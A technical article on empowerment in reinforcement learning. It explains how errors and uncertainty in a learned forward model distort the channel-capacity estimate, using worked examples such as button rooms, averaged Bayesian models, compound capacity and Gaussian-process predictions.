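# How errors and uncertainty in a learned forward model distort an agent's estimate of its own empowerment

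## Empowerment and the forward model it is computed from

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what happens to it next. The idea comes from research on artificial life and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting). The empowerment of a state is the amount of information the agent's actions there can carry into the state it later reaches. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as, in effect, a count of the options "available and visible" to an organism. Researchers often use empowerment as a reward that doesn't depend on a task. An agent that maximises it tends to avoid dead ends and stay where it has choices.

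An agent is in a room with four buttons and four closed doors. Each button always opens one particular door, and no two buttons open the same door. The four actions lead to four distinct outcomes, so the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. To compute this itself, the agent needs the probability that each button opens each door, but it has never pressed a button, so it has no data on this. If it assumes that each button is equally likely to open any of the four doors, it will calculate its empowerment as zero, even though its actual empowerment is still 2 bits.

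### From a forward model to a capacity

The table in this example is a forward model: an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Write $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probabilities that actually hold and $\hat p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the agent's estimate. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest way to learn one, which is to count:

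$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s,a,s'')}$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and landed in $s'$. For a button nobody has pressed, this is zero divided by zero. Whatever number the agent uses there comes from a prior, a default setting or a generalisation from other states.

Mutual information turns such a table into a measure of influence. It is the uncertainty about the next state before one knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

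$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is measured in bits for logarithms to base 2 and in nats for natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If the agent presses the four buttons equally often, an observer who doesn't know which one it pressed is 2 bits uncertain about the door. An observer who knows the button and the wiring has no uncertainty, so the difference is 2 bits.

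The result depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always presses the same button gets a mutual information of zero in the same room. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the best case over all action distributions, which is what information theory calls the channel capacity:

$$C(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s)$$

The maximising distribution is used to score the state, and the agent need never act on it. For n-step empowerment, $A$ stands for a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ for the state at the end of it, and the formula is otherwise unchanged. In a world without randomness, the value is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in $n$ steps (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, reproduce an early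 example, a maze of 10 by 10 cells in which the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Its 5-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable cells) in the most cramped cells to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the best-connected ones.

When outcomes are random, the exponential of the capacity can still be read as an effective number of outcomes, though its behaviour is less obvious. The slides *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, 2011) give the limiting cases. Empowerment is zero if all actions lead to the same state, or to the same distribution over states. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when different actions lead to sets of states that don't overlap, however random the outcome is within each set. Noise therefore reduces empowerment only by making the outcomes of different actions overlap.

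These formulas assume an open-loop agent, which fixes its whole action sequence in advance. A closed-loop agent can adjust later actions to what it observes. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most calculations had used the open-loop form, and they expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. Recent work uses the closed-loop form more. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) starts from the same maximum over $p(A)$, then replaces fixed sequences with closed-loop policies that act over many steps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a human beside a robot and lets each human action depend on everything that has happened so far. In both cases, the empowerment value is still a property of the transition probabilities.

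### Finding the maximum

There is usually no formula for the best action distribution. The standard method for a finite set of actions is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess step by step:

1. Start with every action (or action sequence) equally likely.
2. Mix the outcome distributions of all the actions in those proportions, to get the overall distribution of next states.
3. Score each action by how far its own outcome distribution lies from that mixture. The score is the average, over the action's outcomes, of $\log$ of the action's probability for the outcome divided by the mixture's.
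4. Multiply each action's probability by the exponential of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average score no longer changes. That average is the capacity.

Weight shifts from actions that only duplicate what others do, which score low, to actions with distinctive outcomes. With $N$ actions there are $N^n$ $n$-step sequences to score, so each further step of lookahead multiplies the computation by $N$. Mohamed and Rezende developed their method partly to avoid this growth. It estimates a lower bound on the mutual information from real experience, so it needs no forward model, which they considered hard to learn accurately.

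### A world with three states

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with three states and two actions, A and D. In state 1, A keeps the agent in place with probability 0.9 and moves it to state 2 with probability 0.1, while D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. In state 2, A always keeps the agent in place and D always moves it to state 3. State 3 is absorbing, so the agent stays there whichever action it takes.

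The one-step values can be found almost by inspection. State 3 has zero empowerment because every action there has the same result. State 2 has two actions with separate results, so its empowerment is $\log 2$, or 1 bit. State 1 falls in between because both of its actions can lead to state 2. When Blahut–Arimoto is run on state 1 from an even split, action A scores about 0.47 nats and action D about 0.60, so the first update moves the weights to roughly 47% and 53%. They settle near 46% and 54%, at a capacity of 0.54 nats, or 1.71 effective outcomes.

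Empowerment over longer horizons depends on the n-step probabilities, which come from chaining the one-step probabilities. For instance, an agent that takes action A twice from state 1 is still there with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table gives the effective number of outcomes that Jung and colleagues report. Each cell lists the figure for equally likely action sequences first, then the figure for the maximising distribution.

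| Starting state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.70 / 1.71 | 1.93 / 2.17 | 1.81 / 2.10 | 1.38 / 2.02 |
| State 2 | 2 / 2 | 1.75 / 2 | 1.45 / 2 | 1.14 / 2 |
| State 3 (absorbing) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The row for state 2 shows why to use capacity rather than the mutual information under equally likely action sequences. In state 2 the agent can either stay or fall into state 3, but only one of the 32 possible five-step sequences (A five times) keeps it in state 2. The other 31 all end in state 3. If all sequences are equally likely, the mutual information corresponds to only 1.14 effective outcomes. The maximising distribution puts half its weight on the one sequence that stays, so it recovers both options. Jung and colleagues give a more extreme example with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. Mutual information under uniform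 actions is about 0.05 nats, while capacity is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

This sensitivity to a single distinctive action is useful when the probabilities are right. It also means that one wrong entry in the table can change the empowerment estimate a lot if it makes an action look distinctive.

### True and computed empowerment

The three-state example took the transition probabilities as known. Much of the early work on empowerment did the same. As Salge and colleagues put it, that work assumed that the agent had somehow obtained a good enough model. Strictly speaking, learning the model is not part of the empowerment formalism.

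An agent's true empowerment is the capacity under the real dynamics, $p$, but an agent that has to learn its model can only compute the capacity under its forward model, $\hat p$. Salge and colleagues make the same distinction when they call the value an agent works with an approximation of its own empowerment, which the quality of its world model can skew. The agent also uses the model to find the action distribution that maximises information transfer, so the distribution that achieves the capacity of $\hat p$ may do much worse in the real channel.

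A model's predictive accuracy is only loosely related to the accuracy of the empowerment computed from it. Suppose the agent in the button room is certain which door each button opens, with one door per button, but is wrong about every door. Its computed empowerment is still 2 bits, which is correct, because capacity depends on whether the outcomes are distinguishable, not on which button produces which outcome. Now suppose an agent in the three-state world has a model that is perfect except that it wrongly predicts that action D leads from state 3 to state 2. The agent's computed one-step empowerment in state 3 is 1 bit, when the true value is zero.

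Longer horizons make model errors worse because agents commonly build n-step predictions by feeding one-step predictions back into the model. Moerland and colleagues warn that the errors can accumulate until the predictions diverge from the true dynamics. Even in the three-state world, an agent that estimates a one-step probability of 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 will estimate a two-step probability of 0.64 when the true value is 0.81.

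The model must also be causal, meaning that it describes what happens when the agent *sets* the action. Salge and colleagues allow estimates from observed data only if one can rule out a common cause of the action and the outcome. If the agent happened to press the red button only when a door was about to open anyway, its counts would make the button appear to control the door when it doesn't.

### Why a prediction can be vague

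In the button example, the forward model might give each button a 25% chance of opening each door. Quite different situations could produce those probabilities.

The wiring may be fixed, but the agent may not have tried it. The agent then has epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the dynamics are, and in this room one press of each button would remove it. Or the mechanism may pick a door at random on every press. The spread is then transition noise (also called aleatoric uncertainty), and even a thousand presses would not change the prediction. Moerland and colleagues also distinguish the two by whether more data reduces the uncertainty, and they add that epistemic uncertainty matters even in a world with no randomness.

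A vague prediction can also come from a misspecified model, one whose assumed form cannot match the true dynamics however much data it gets. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a forward model whose predicted distribution can have only one peak. When an action can lead to any of several separate outcomes, the model predicts a wide distribution centred between them. A misspecified model can also make a precise prediction that is wrong. According to Moerland and colleagues, a neural network that outputs one next state and is trained on squared error learns the average of the possible outcomes, which may be a state that never occurs.

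These boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state, and then the same uncertainty looks like ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to the chosen model class. Error from a wrong model class is especially hard to classify. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that one school counts it as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within the class, while another objects that a better class would remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects reducibility as the defining criterion for epistemic uncertainty.

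For empowerment, we can avoid most of this dispute by first defining what counts as a state and which models the agent considers. Transition noise is then any randomness left in the true dynamics given that state. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which candidate model is right, and misspecification means that none of them is.

The capacity formula takes only a set of transition probabilities as input, so it can't distinguish an agent's uncertainty about the dynamics from randomness in the dynamics themselves. An agent can assign the same probabilities to a room whose wiring it doesn't know and a room whose mechanism is random. It then computes the same empowerment for both, although the true values are 2 bits for the first and zero for the second. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that a state gets a lower value when the agent models its dynamics with great uncertainty, and they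 left open how to separate truly random states from those the agent doesn't yet know well. Some learning methods, such as Gaussian processes, estimate epistemic uncertainty, but that information is lost when the agent combines everything into one table of transition probabilities and computes the capacity from it.

Model errors can therefore make the empowerment estimate too low or too high. Underestimates typically occur because the model hasn't learned to distinguish the outcomes of different actions, as with the untried buttons. Overestimates can occur when the model distinguishes outcomes that are actually the same, as with the imaginary exit from state 3. A single forward model can underestimate empowerment in some states and overestimate it in others. Since an agent uses these estimates to choose where to go, even an error of a fraction of a bit matters if it reverses the ranking of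 two states.

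## Why averaging over possible dynamics changes the estimate

The capacity formula does not distinguish ignorance from noise, so an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid a barely explored state just as it avoids a truly random one. Salge, Glackin and Polani argued in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) that exploring the unfamiliar state and updating the model would serve the agent's long-term empowerment better than avoiding it would. They added that little was known about the theory beyond such qualitative points.

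An agent that is unsure of the dynamics has a set of candidate models and a probability for each. The usual way to combine them into a single forward model is to average them, which makes the agent's ignorance look like randomness in the environment.

### The averaged model and the average candidate

Let $\Theta$ stand for the unknown dynamics and $w(\theta)$ for the probability the agent gives to candidate $\theta$. The averaged model is

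$$\bar p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\, p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the candidates form a continuum. Suppose the agent draws its action from a fixed distribution $p(a)$ that doesn't depend on $\Theta$, which is reasonable since it doesn't know $\Theta$. The starting state $s$ is fixed too, so the formulas below leave it out.

An observer who knows the true dynamics and sees the outcome learns, on average over the candidates, $I(A;S' \mid \Theta)$ about the action. An observer who has only the agent's beliefs learns $I(A;S')$, the mutual information under the averaged model. To compare the two, take the information that the outcome and the dynamics together carry about the action, and split it up in both possible orders:

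$$I(A;S',\Theta) = I(A;\Theta) + I(A;S' \mid \Theta) = I(A;S') + I(A;\Theta \mid S')$$

The term $I(A;\Theta)$ is zero because the agent chose its action without regard to the true dynamics. That leaves an exact expression for the gap:

$$I(A;S' \mid \Theta) - I(A;S') = I(A;\Theta \mid S')$$

The right-hand side is the extra information about the action that an observer who has already seen the outcome would gain by learning the dynamics. It can't be negative, so for a fixed action distribution, the mutual information of the averaged model is at most the average of the candidates' mutual informations. In other words, mutual information is a convex function of the channel.

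The same holds for capacity. Let $p^*$ be the action distribution that is best for the averaged model, and write $I_\theta(p^*)$ for the mutual information it achieves under candidate $\theta$. Then

$$C(\bar p) \;\le\; \sum_\theta w(\theta)\, I_\theta(p^*) \;\le\; \sum_\theta w(\theta)\, C(p_\theta)$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the gap identity. The right-hand one holds because each candidate's best action distribution does at least as well as $p^*$ under that candidate.

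The identity also implies that the gap is zero if the outcome alone reveals either the action or the dynamics. Médard (2000), in *The Effect upon Channel Capacity in Wireless Communications*, derives the same relation for a radio link whose strength the receiver doesn't know, and notes both cases. Uncertainty also doesn't change the capacity when it concerns only actions the agent can do without. In a room with three buttons and two doors, an agent might know that button 1 opens the left door and button 3 the right one, but never have tried button 2. The best distribution over actions leaves out button 2, so the capacity is 1 bit under both the averaged model and every candidate.

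The loss, $I(A;\Theta \mid S')$, also can't exceed $H(\Theta)$, the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. An agent that considers two models equally likely therefore loses at most 1 bit for any given action distribution, however many actions it has.

Empowerment researchers had already made a similar argument about an agent that doesn't know which state it is in. Salge and colleagues reported it in 2013 and credited it to Capdepuy's 2010 doctoral thesis. An agent with no information about its current state has a "context-free" empowerment, computed from dynamics averaged over all the states it might be in. This is never more than the average empowerment of an agent that knows roughly which state it is in, which is never more than that of an agent that knows exactly. In 2014 Salge and colleagues illustrated the extreme case with an agent that can step in four directions on an infinite grid.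 The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows its position, but its context-free empowerment is zero if it has no idea where it is, because it can't predict where any step will leave it. They also pointed out that an agent can get the full value without knowing its exact state, as long as it can tell apart states in which its actions have different effects. The same reasoning applies when the agent doesn't know the dynamics rather than its position.

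### Two buttons and two doors

Averaging over possible dynamics can reduce the empowerment estimate to zero, as a smaller version of the earlier button room shows. The room has two buttons and two doors, and the agent knows that the buttons open different doors but not which opens which. Either wiring gives 1 bit of empowerment. If the agent thinks the two wirings are equally likely, its averaged model has each button opening each door half the time, so the channel capacity is zero.

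The gap identity accounts for the whole missing bit. An observer who sees the left door open but doesn't know the wiring learns nothing about which button the agent pressed. If the observer then learns the wiring, they know which button it was.

Now suppose the agent has some evidence and gives one wiring a probability $c$. Its averaged model is a channel that delivers the expected door with probability $c$ and the other door otherwise. The capacity is

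$$1 + c\log_2 c + (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

| Confidence in the likelier wiring | Computed empowerment (bits) | True empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1 |

As the agent becomes more certain of the wiring, its empowerment estimate rises slowly at first. At 90% certainty, the estimate is still only about half the true value.

These figures are the same if the agent favours the wrong wiring. A cruder agent that picked one wiring and treated it as the truth (a plug-in estimate) would compute the correct 1 bit whichever it picked. So in this room, the more careful treatment of uncertainty gives the less accurate estimate of true empowerment.

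### When the agent knows some actions better than others

In the two-button room, the agent is equally uncertain about both buttons, so the averaged model predicts the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, for each. When the agent is more uncertain about some actions than others, the averaged model can instead attribute control to the agent that it doesn't have.

Suppose the agent has tried one action and knows that it leads to state 0. It has never tried the other and gives it an equal chance of leading to any of $K$ states, including state 0. Under the averaged model the actions look different, since one always leads to state 0 and the other usually doesn't. The capacity is

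$$C = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{K}\,K^{-1/(K-1)}\right)$$

which is 0.32 bits for $K=2$, 0.76 for $K=10$ and 0.96 for $K=100$. It approaches 1 bit as $K$ grows. If the untried action in fact leads to state 0 as well, the agent has no control at all, and the whole figure is an illusion.

This is consistent with the convexity argument, which concerns the average over the agent's candidates, not the one that happens to be true. With $K=10$, the untried action leads somewhere new in nine of the candidates, each with a capacity of 1 bit, and the tenth has a capacity of zero, so the average is 0.9 bits. The averaged model's capacity is 0.76 bits, which is below that average, as convexity requires. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, it will underestimate its empowerment by 0.24 bits nine times out of ten and overestimate it by 0.76 bits one time in ten.

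A uniform distribution over all states is a convenient default for an untried action, but it is seldom accurate, because in many environments an untried step is quite likely to do nothing. In the 10 by 10 maze described earlier, for example, an agent that steps into a wall stays in its cell. Suppose the agent is in a cell with walls on all four sides. It knows that staying put keeps it there, and it spreads the outcome of each untried step evenly over all 100 cells. It will compute an empowerment of 0.96 bits even though it can't leave the cell. The figure is the same whether one step is untried or four, because the averaged model gives every untried step the same distribution of outcomes.

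Computed empowerment can also rise and then fall as the agent learns, even if the true value never changes. Take a state where two actions both lead to state 0, and ten states are possible. Before the agent has tried either action, it predicts a uniform distribution for both and computes zero empowerment. After trying one, it computes 0.76 bits, and after trying both, it computes zero. When it has tried only one, it ranks this state above the two-button room where it is 90% sure of the wiring, for which it computes 0.53 bits. The true empowerment is zero in this state and 1 bit in the room.

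### Averaging over a sequence of actions

For n-step empowerment, the agent can average the candidate models at each step or over the whole sequence, and the choice has a large effect on the estimate.

A robot stands at position 0 on a line. One of its two commands moves it one place left and the other moves it one place right, but it doesn't know which is which and assigns equal probability to the two possibilities. By giving two commands in a row, it can end at −2, 0 or 2, so its true 2-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

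Suppose the robot averages its one-step model over the two possible wirings and then chains the result. Each command then goes left or right with equal probability at every step, so all four command sequences have the same predicted outcome, and the computed empowerment is zero. But the wiring, though unknown, doesn't change between steps, so giving one of each command always brings the robot back to 0, while giving the same command twice takes it to −2 or 2, depending on the wiring. If the robot predicts the result of each whole sequence under each wiring and then averages, it finds these two distinguishable options and computes an empowerment of 1 bit.

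The difference grows with the horizon. With ten commands the robot can reach 11 positions, so its true empowerment is 3.46 bits. If it averages over whole sequences, it can't choose a direction but can still choose among six distances from the start, so it estimates 2.58 bits. The loss is within the 1-bit limit for two equally likely models. Chaining the averaged one-step model still gives zero, because it treats a fixed unknown as if it were redrawn at random at every step.

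In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) define empowerment for an agent that learns its model by Bayesian inference. They show that empowerment and other motivations can use the same inference machinery as active inference, a theory that puts perception and action under a single principle. The model's unknown parameters describe how the environment responds to actions and how the sensors report it. The agent updates its beliefs about these parameters from its whole history. For each possible action sequence, it then computes a distribution over the final sensor reading by integrating over the parameters and the unknown current state. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between action sequences and final sensor readings that these distributions allow.

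A Bayesian agent of this kind therefore computes the capacity of the averaged model, so both distortions above apply to it. It avoids the robot's chaining error because the integral over parameters is outside the product over time steps, which keeps each candidate fixed for the whole sequence. The agent evaluates the empowerment it will have after some first actions, but it sums over whatever it would observe on the way, so the value doesn't account for what it would learn from those observations.

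Biehl and colleagues also describe Thompson sampling, an alternative in which the agent draws one candidate at random according to its beliefs and evaluates its actions as if that candidate were true. In the two-button room, it would compute 1 bit whichever wiring it drew. In the state with one known action and ten possible results for the other, it would compute 1 bit nine times out of ten and zero otherwise. The expected estimate is the mean of the candidates' capacities, which is never below the averaged model's capacity.

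Among the other motivations in the same framework is knowledge seeking, which rewards an agent for how much its observations should teach it about the parameters. For one step, and averaged over the agent's actions, that reward is $I(\Theta;S' \mid A)$. The gap identity can be rewritten in terms of it:

$$I(A;\Theta \mid S') = I(\Theta;S' \mid A) - I(\Theta;S')$$

Averaging therefore never removes more information from empowerment than a knowledge-seeking agent can gain. In the two-button room with even odds, both amounts are one bit, and the room is worth zero to an empowerment maximiser.

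### A gain known only approximately

Radio engineers meet the same problem with continuous signals. The channel multiplies the transmitted signal by a gain and adds noise, and the receiver knows the gain only approximately. For an agent, the signal might be a motor command, and the gain is how far the state moves per unit of command:

$$S' = (g + \tilde G)\,A + Z$$

Here $g$ is the agent's estimate of the gain, $\tilde G$ is the unknown error in that estimate, with mean zero and variance $v$, and $Z$ is Gaussian transition noise with variance $N$. The mean square of the agent's actions, called their power, is at most $P$. Without this limit, the agent could space its actions so far apart that the noise wouldn't matter, and its empowerment would be infinite.

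The term $\tilde G A$ is the part of the agent's effect that it can't predict. Its variance is $vP$, so unlike ordinary noise it grows with the strength of the agent's own actions. Médard gives bounds on either side of the capacity, which in bits are

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{vP+N}\right) \;\le\; C(\bar p) \;\le\; \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{(g^2+v)P}{N}\right)$$

The gain error acts entirely as additional Gaussian noise at the lower bound and entirely as additional transmission power at the upper bound. *Crystallization in large wireless networks* (2007) gives the lower bound in the same form for complex-valued signals.

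With a gain of 1, a power of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, an agent that is certain of the gain computes $\tfrac12\log_2 11$, or 1.73 bits. If the estimate of the gain has an error variance of 0.4, the guaranteed figure drops to $\tfrac12\log_2 3$, or 0.79 bits. The upper bound is 1.95 bits, which is above 1.73 because the real gain might be larger than the estimate.

The lower bound comes from how well an observer could guess the action from the outcome using a linear rule. The actions are Gaussian with variance 1. The best linear guess has an error variance of 1/11 when the observer knows the gain exactly and 1/3 when the gain is uncertain. Half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the variance falls is 1.73 bits for the known gain and 0.79 bits for the uncertain gain. Empowerment with the uncertain gain is at least 0.79 bits, because a better guessing rule or action distribution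 could only raise that figure.

Stronger actions help much less when the gain is uncertain:

| Power $P$ | Capacity with gain known exactly (bits) | Guaranteed with error variance 0.4 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column levels off at about 0.90 bits, because beyond a certain power the agent amplifies its own unpredictability as fast as its signal. Pastore, Koch and Rodríguez Fonollosa (2013), in *A Rate-Splitting Approach to Fading Channels with Imperfect Channel-State Information*, explain that the information levels off when the signal has to be Gaussian, provided the gain error has a finite entropy. Without the Gaussian restriction, the capacity has no ceiling, but it may grow only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the power.

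They also show that the lower bound underestimates the achievable rate even for Gaussian signals. Their method splits the signal into two independent parts. The receiver first decodes one part while treating the other as noise. This tells it something about how strong the signal was, and so how much scatter to expect from the gain error, which helps it decode the other part. The rates of the two parts add up to strictly more than the original bound. An agent that adds a fixed allowance for model error to its noise term will therefore compute less empowerment than its averaged model permits, because the allowance ignores that scatter grows with the size of the command.

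The loss disappears as measurement improves, because the two bounds meet at the capacity for a known gain as the error variance goes to zero. Médard notes that a receiver could measure an unchanging channel to any precision, so uncertainty persists only because real channels drift. Measurement also takes time, and Hassibi and Hochwald, in *How much training is needed in multiple-antenna wireless links?* (2003), study how to divide limited time between training and sending data. With too little training the receiver learns the channel badly, and with too much there is no time left to send data before the channel changes. An agent whose environment drifts faces a similar choice between testing its actions and using them.

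### Whether the averaged figure is a mistake

The averaged figure is arguably correct. If someone asks the agent in the two-button room to open the left door, it will succeed half the time whichever button it presses. Its next press can't convey any information to an observer who shares its beliefs, which matches the estimate of zero bits. This also fits the original idea fairly well, since Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as control that the agent can sense, not control alone.

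However, the estimate of zero is one bit too low for the room itself, and capacity doesn't depend on whether the agent can open a chosen door.

The usual way of choosing actions treats two kinds of uncertainty inconsistently, even though a single observation might resolve either. When an action might lead to any of several states, Salge and colleagues recommend computing the empowerment of each state and averaging the results, and they warn that this differs from the empowerment of the averaged dynamics. Averaging the results makes sense if the agent will see which state it has reached. But when the agent is unsure what its actions do in a given state, it averages the dynamics, as if it would never find out.

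Information theory has another answer to an unknown channel, which doesn't average at all. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian (1959), in *The Capacity of a Class of Channels*, extended Shannon's theorem to a sender and receiver who know only that their channel belongs to some class, and whose code has to work for every member of it. The highest rate they can attain is the compound capacity. For a finite set of candidates it is

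$$C_{\text{compound}} = \max_{p(a)} \min_\theta I_\theta(A;S')$$

The agent picks one action distribution, and the candidate under which that distribution does worst sets the value.

| Situation | Averaged model (bits) | Compound capacity (bits) | Mean of candidates' capacities (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, even odds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two buttons, 90% confidence | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| One known action, other uniform over 2 states | 0.32 | 0 | 0.5 |
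| One known action, other uniform over 10 states | 0.76 | 0 | 0.9 |

The averaged model's capacity can be lower or higher than the compound capacity. It is lower in the two-button room, where pressing the buttons equally often gives 1 bit under both wirings, so the compound capacity is 1 bit. With one known and one untried action, it is higher, because the compound capacity is zero when one candidate model has both actions doing the same thing.

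Compound capacity never exceeds true empowerment, as long as the true dynamics are among the candidates. In the enclosed cell, it would have been zero. But it doesn't depend on how likely each candidate is. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to a model in which its actions have no effect, its compound capacity is zero. An agent that used it as a reward would get no reward in almost any place it hadn't thoroughly tested.

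It is also a long-run rate. It applies when the sender can use the same fixed channel many times, so that the receiver can work out from the outputs which channel it is. In the two-button room, for example, suppose the doors close again after each press, and an observer who starts with even odds on the wiring watches $n$ presses. The outcomes can carry up to $n$ bits, but 1 bit is lost to the uncertainty about the wiring, so at most $n-1$ bits are about the agent's choices. This limit is 0 bits for a single press and approaches 1 bit per press over a long series.

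Whether the averaged figure misleads an agent therefore depends on how long it will stay and whether it can try again. In a second room, the agent knows the wiring, but the mechanism itself opens the wrong door 10% of the time. Under the averaged model, empowerment is zero in the unfamiliar room and 0.53 bits in the second, so an agent that maximises computed empowerment goes to the second. That is the right choice for one press and still slightly better for two, with 1.06 bits against 1. From the third press on, the unfamiliar room is better, with 2 bits against 1.59 for three presses, and its lead grows with each further press. But if the first press might lock the agent in permanently, it may get no later presses, so it should use the low figure for the unfamiliar room.

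## Gaussian-process models and the optimism correction

An agent can tolerate underestimating its empowerment in unfamiliar places if it knows which places are unfamiliar. A Gaussian process, a standard method for fitting functions to data, provides this information by giving each prediction a variance that is small near the data and large far from them. Jung and colleagues used Gaussian processes to compute empowerment for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its dynamics, and they added a correction that makes uncertain actions more attractive. Their method can underestimate empowerment because of uncertainty about the dynamics, and can overestimate it because of a shortcut in forecasting several steps ahead.

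### A distribution over functions

Take one action and one state variable, and let $f(x)$ be the change that the action causes in state $x$. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the possible functions $f$. Before the agent has any data, it assumes that the values of $f$ at any set of states follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean is usually zero everywhere, and a function called the kernel sets the covariance between any two values. A common choice, for a single state variable, is

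$$k(x,x') = v\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The prior variance $v$ describes how large the agent expects changes to be before seeing any. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which $f$ keeps similar values.

Learning means conditioning this distribution on the observed changes. If the agent has observed changes $y$ at several states, with noise of variance $N$, its beliefs about $f(x)$ are Gaussian with

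$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K+NI)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = v - k_x^\top (K+NI)^{-1}k_x$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of observed states, and $k_x$ holds those between $x$ and each observed state. The mean is a weighted sum of past observations, with weights that shrink with distance from $x$. The variance equals $v$ far from the data and is smaller near them. To predict the next outcome rather than only $f$, the agent adds $N$ to this variance.

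Once the kernel is fixed, the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ depends only on where the agent has collected data, not on the changes $y$ it observed there, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. The observed changes still affect the variance indirectly, because the agent normally picks the values of $v$, $\ell$ and $N$ that make its data most probable.

### From recorded transitions to an empowerment value

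Jung and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process for every combination of action and state variable. Their pendulum has two state variables (angle and angular velocity) and five possible motor torques, so its model consists of ten processes. Each process predicts the change in one variable under one torque and is trained only on transitions in which the agent used that torque, so data from one torque don't improve predictions for another.

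For a given state and action, the processes together predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Its mean is the current state plus the predicted changes. Its covariance matrix is diagonal, so the method treats errors in the predicted angle and in the predicted velocity as independent.

Gaussian predictions do not make the capacity easy to compute. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm compares each action's outcome distribution with the mixture over all actions, and a mixture of Gaussians has no simple formula for its entropy. Jung and colleagues therefore estimate each action's score by Monte Carlo integration, which means averaging over random samples:

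$$d_i \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\frac{\hat p(x'_{ij}\mid x,a_i)}{\sum_k p(a_k)\,\hat p(x'_{ij}\mid x,a_k)}$$

The samples $x'_{i1},\dots,x'_{iM}$ come from the predicted outcome distribution of action sequence $a_i$. A sample adds a lot to the score if $a_i$ was much more likely than the other sequences to produce it. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

Choosing one of five torques at each of three steps gives 125 possible sequences. Jung and colleagues draw 200 samples for each sequence and evaluate every sample under all 125 predictions, which requires about 3.1 million probability density evaluations per state. Before each move, the agent does this for five candidate states, one for each torque.

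Sampling introduces error even when the model is perfect. Jung and colleagues had an empowerment maximiser balance a simulated bicycle with known dynamics. Starting upright, it recovered from a roll of 20 degrees per second to one side but not from the same roll to the other. With more samples, it recovered from both.

### Far from the data

Suppose an agent moves along a line. One action always moves it 1 unit left and the other 1 unit right, with transition noise of variance 0.01, so its true empowerment is almost exactly 1 bit everywhere. The agent has tried each action once, at position 0, and fits a Gaussian process to each with prior variance 1 and length scale 1.

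| Distance from position 0 | Predicted change (left / right) | Predicted standard deviation | Computed empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 / +0.99 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.87 / +0.87 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 1 | −0.60 / +0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2 | −0.13 / +0.13 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

As the agent moves away from its data, both predicted means shrink towards zero and the spread grows. At a distance of 2, the model predicts nearly the same thing for both actions, namely that the agent will probably stay about where it is, give or take 1 unit. This is the untried-buttons effect again, but it sets in gradually with distance.

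The estimate doesn't always fall to zero. Jung and colleagues give each process its own kernel settings, so the prior variances can differ between actions. If one action has a prior standard deviation of 1 and another has 2, the agent computes about 0.14 bits in a region where it has no data on either. It would treat a large jump as evidence that the second action was taken. This is a small case of imaginary control, because the difference in variance reflects what happened in other regions.

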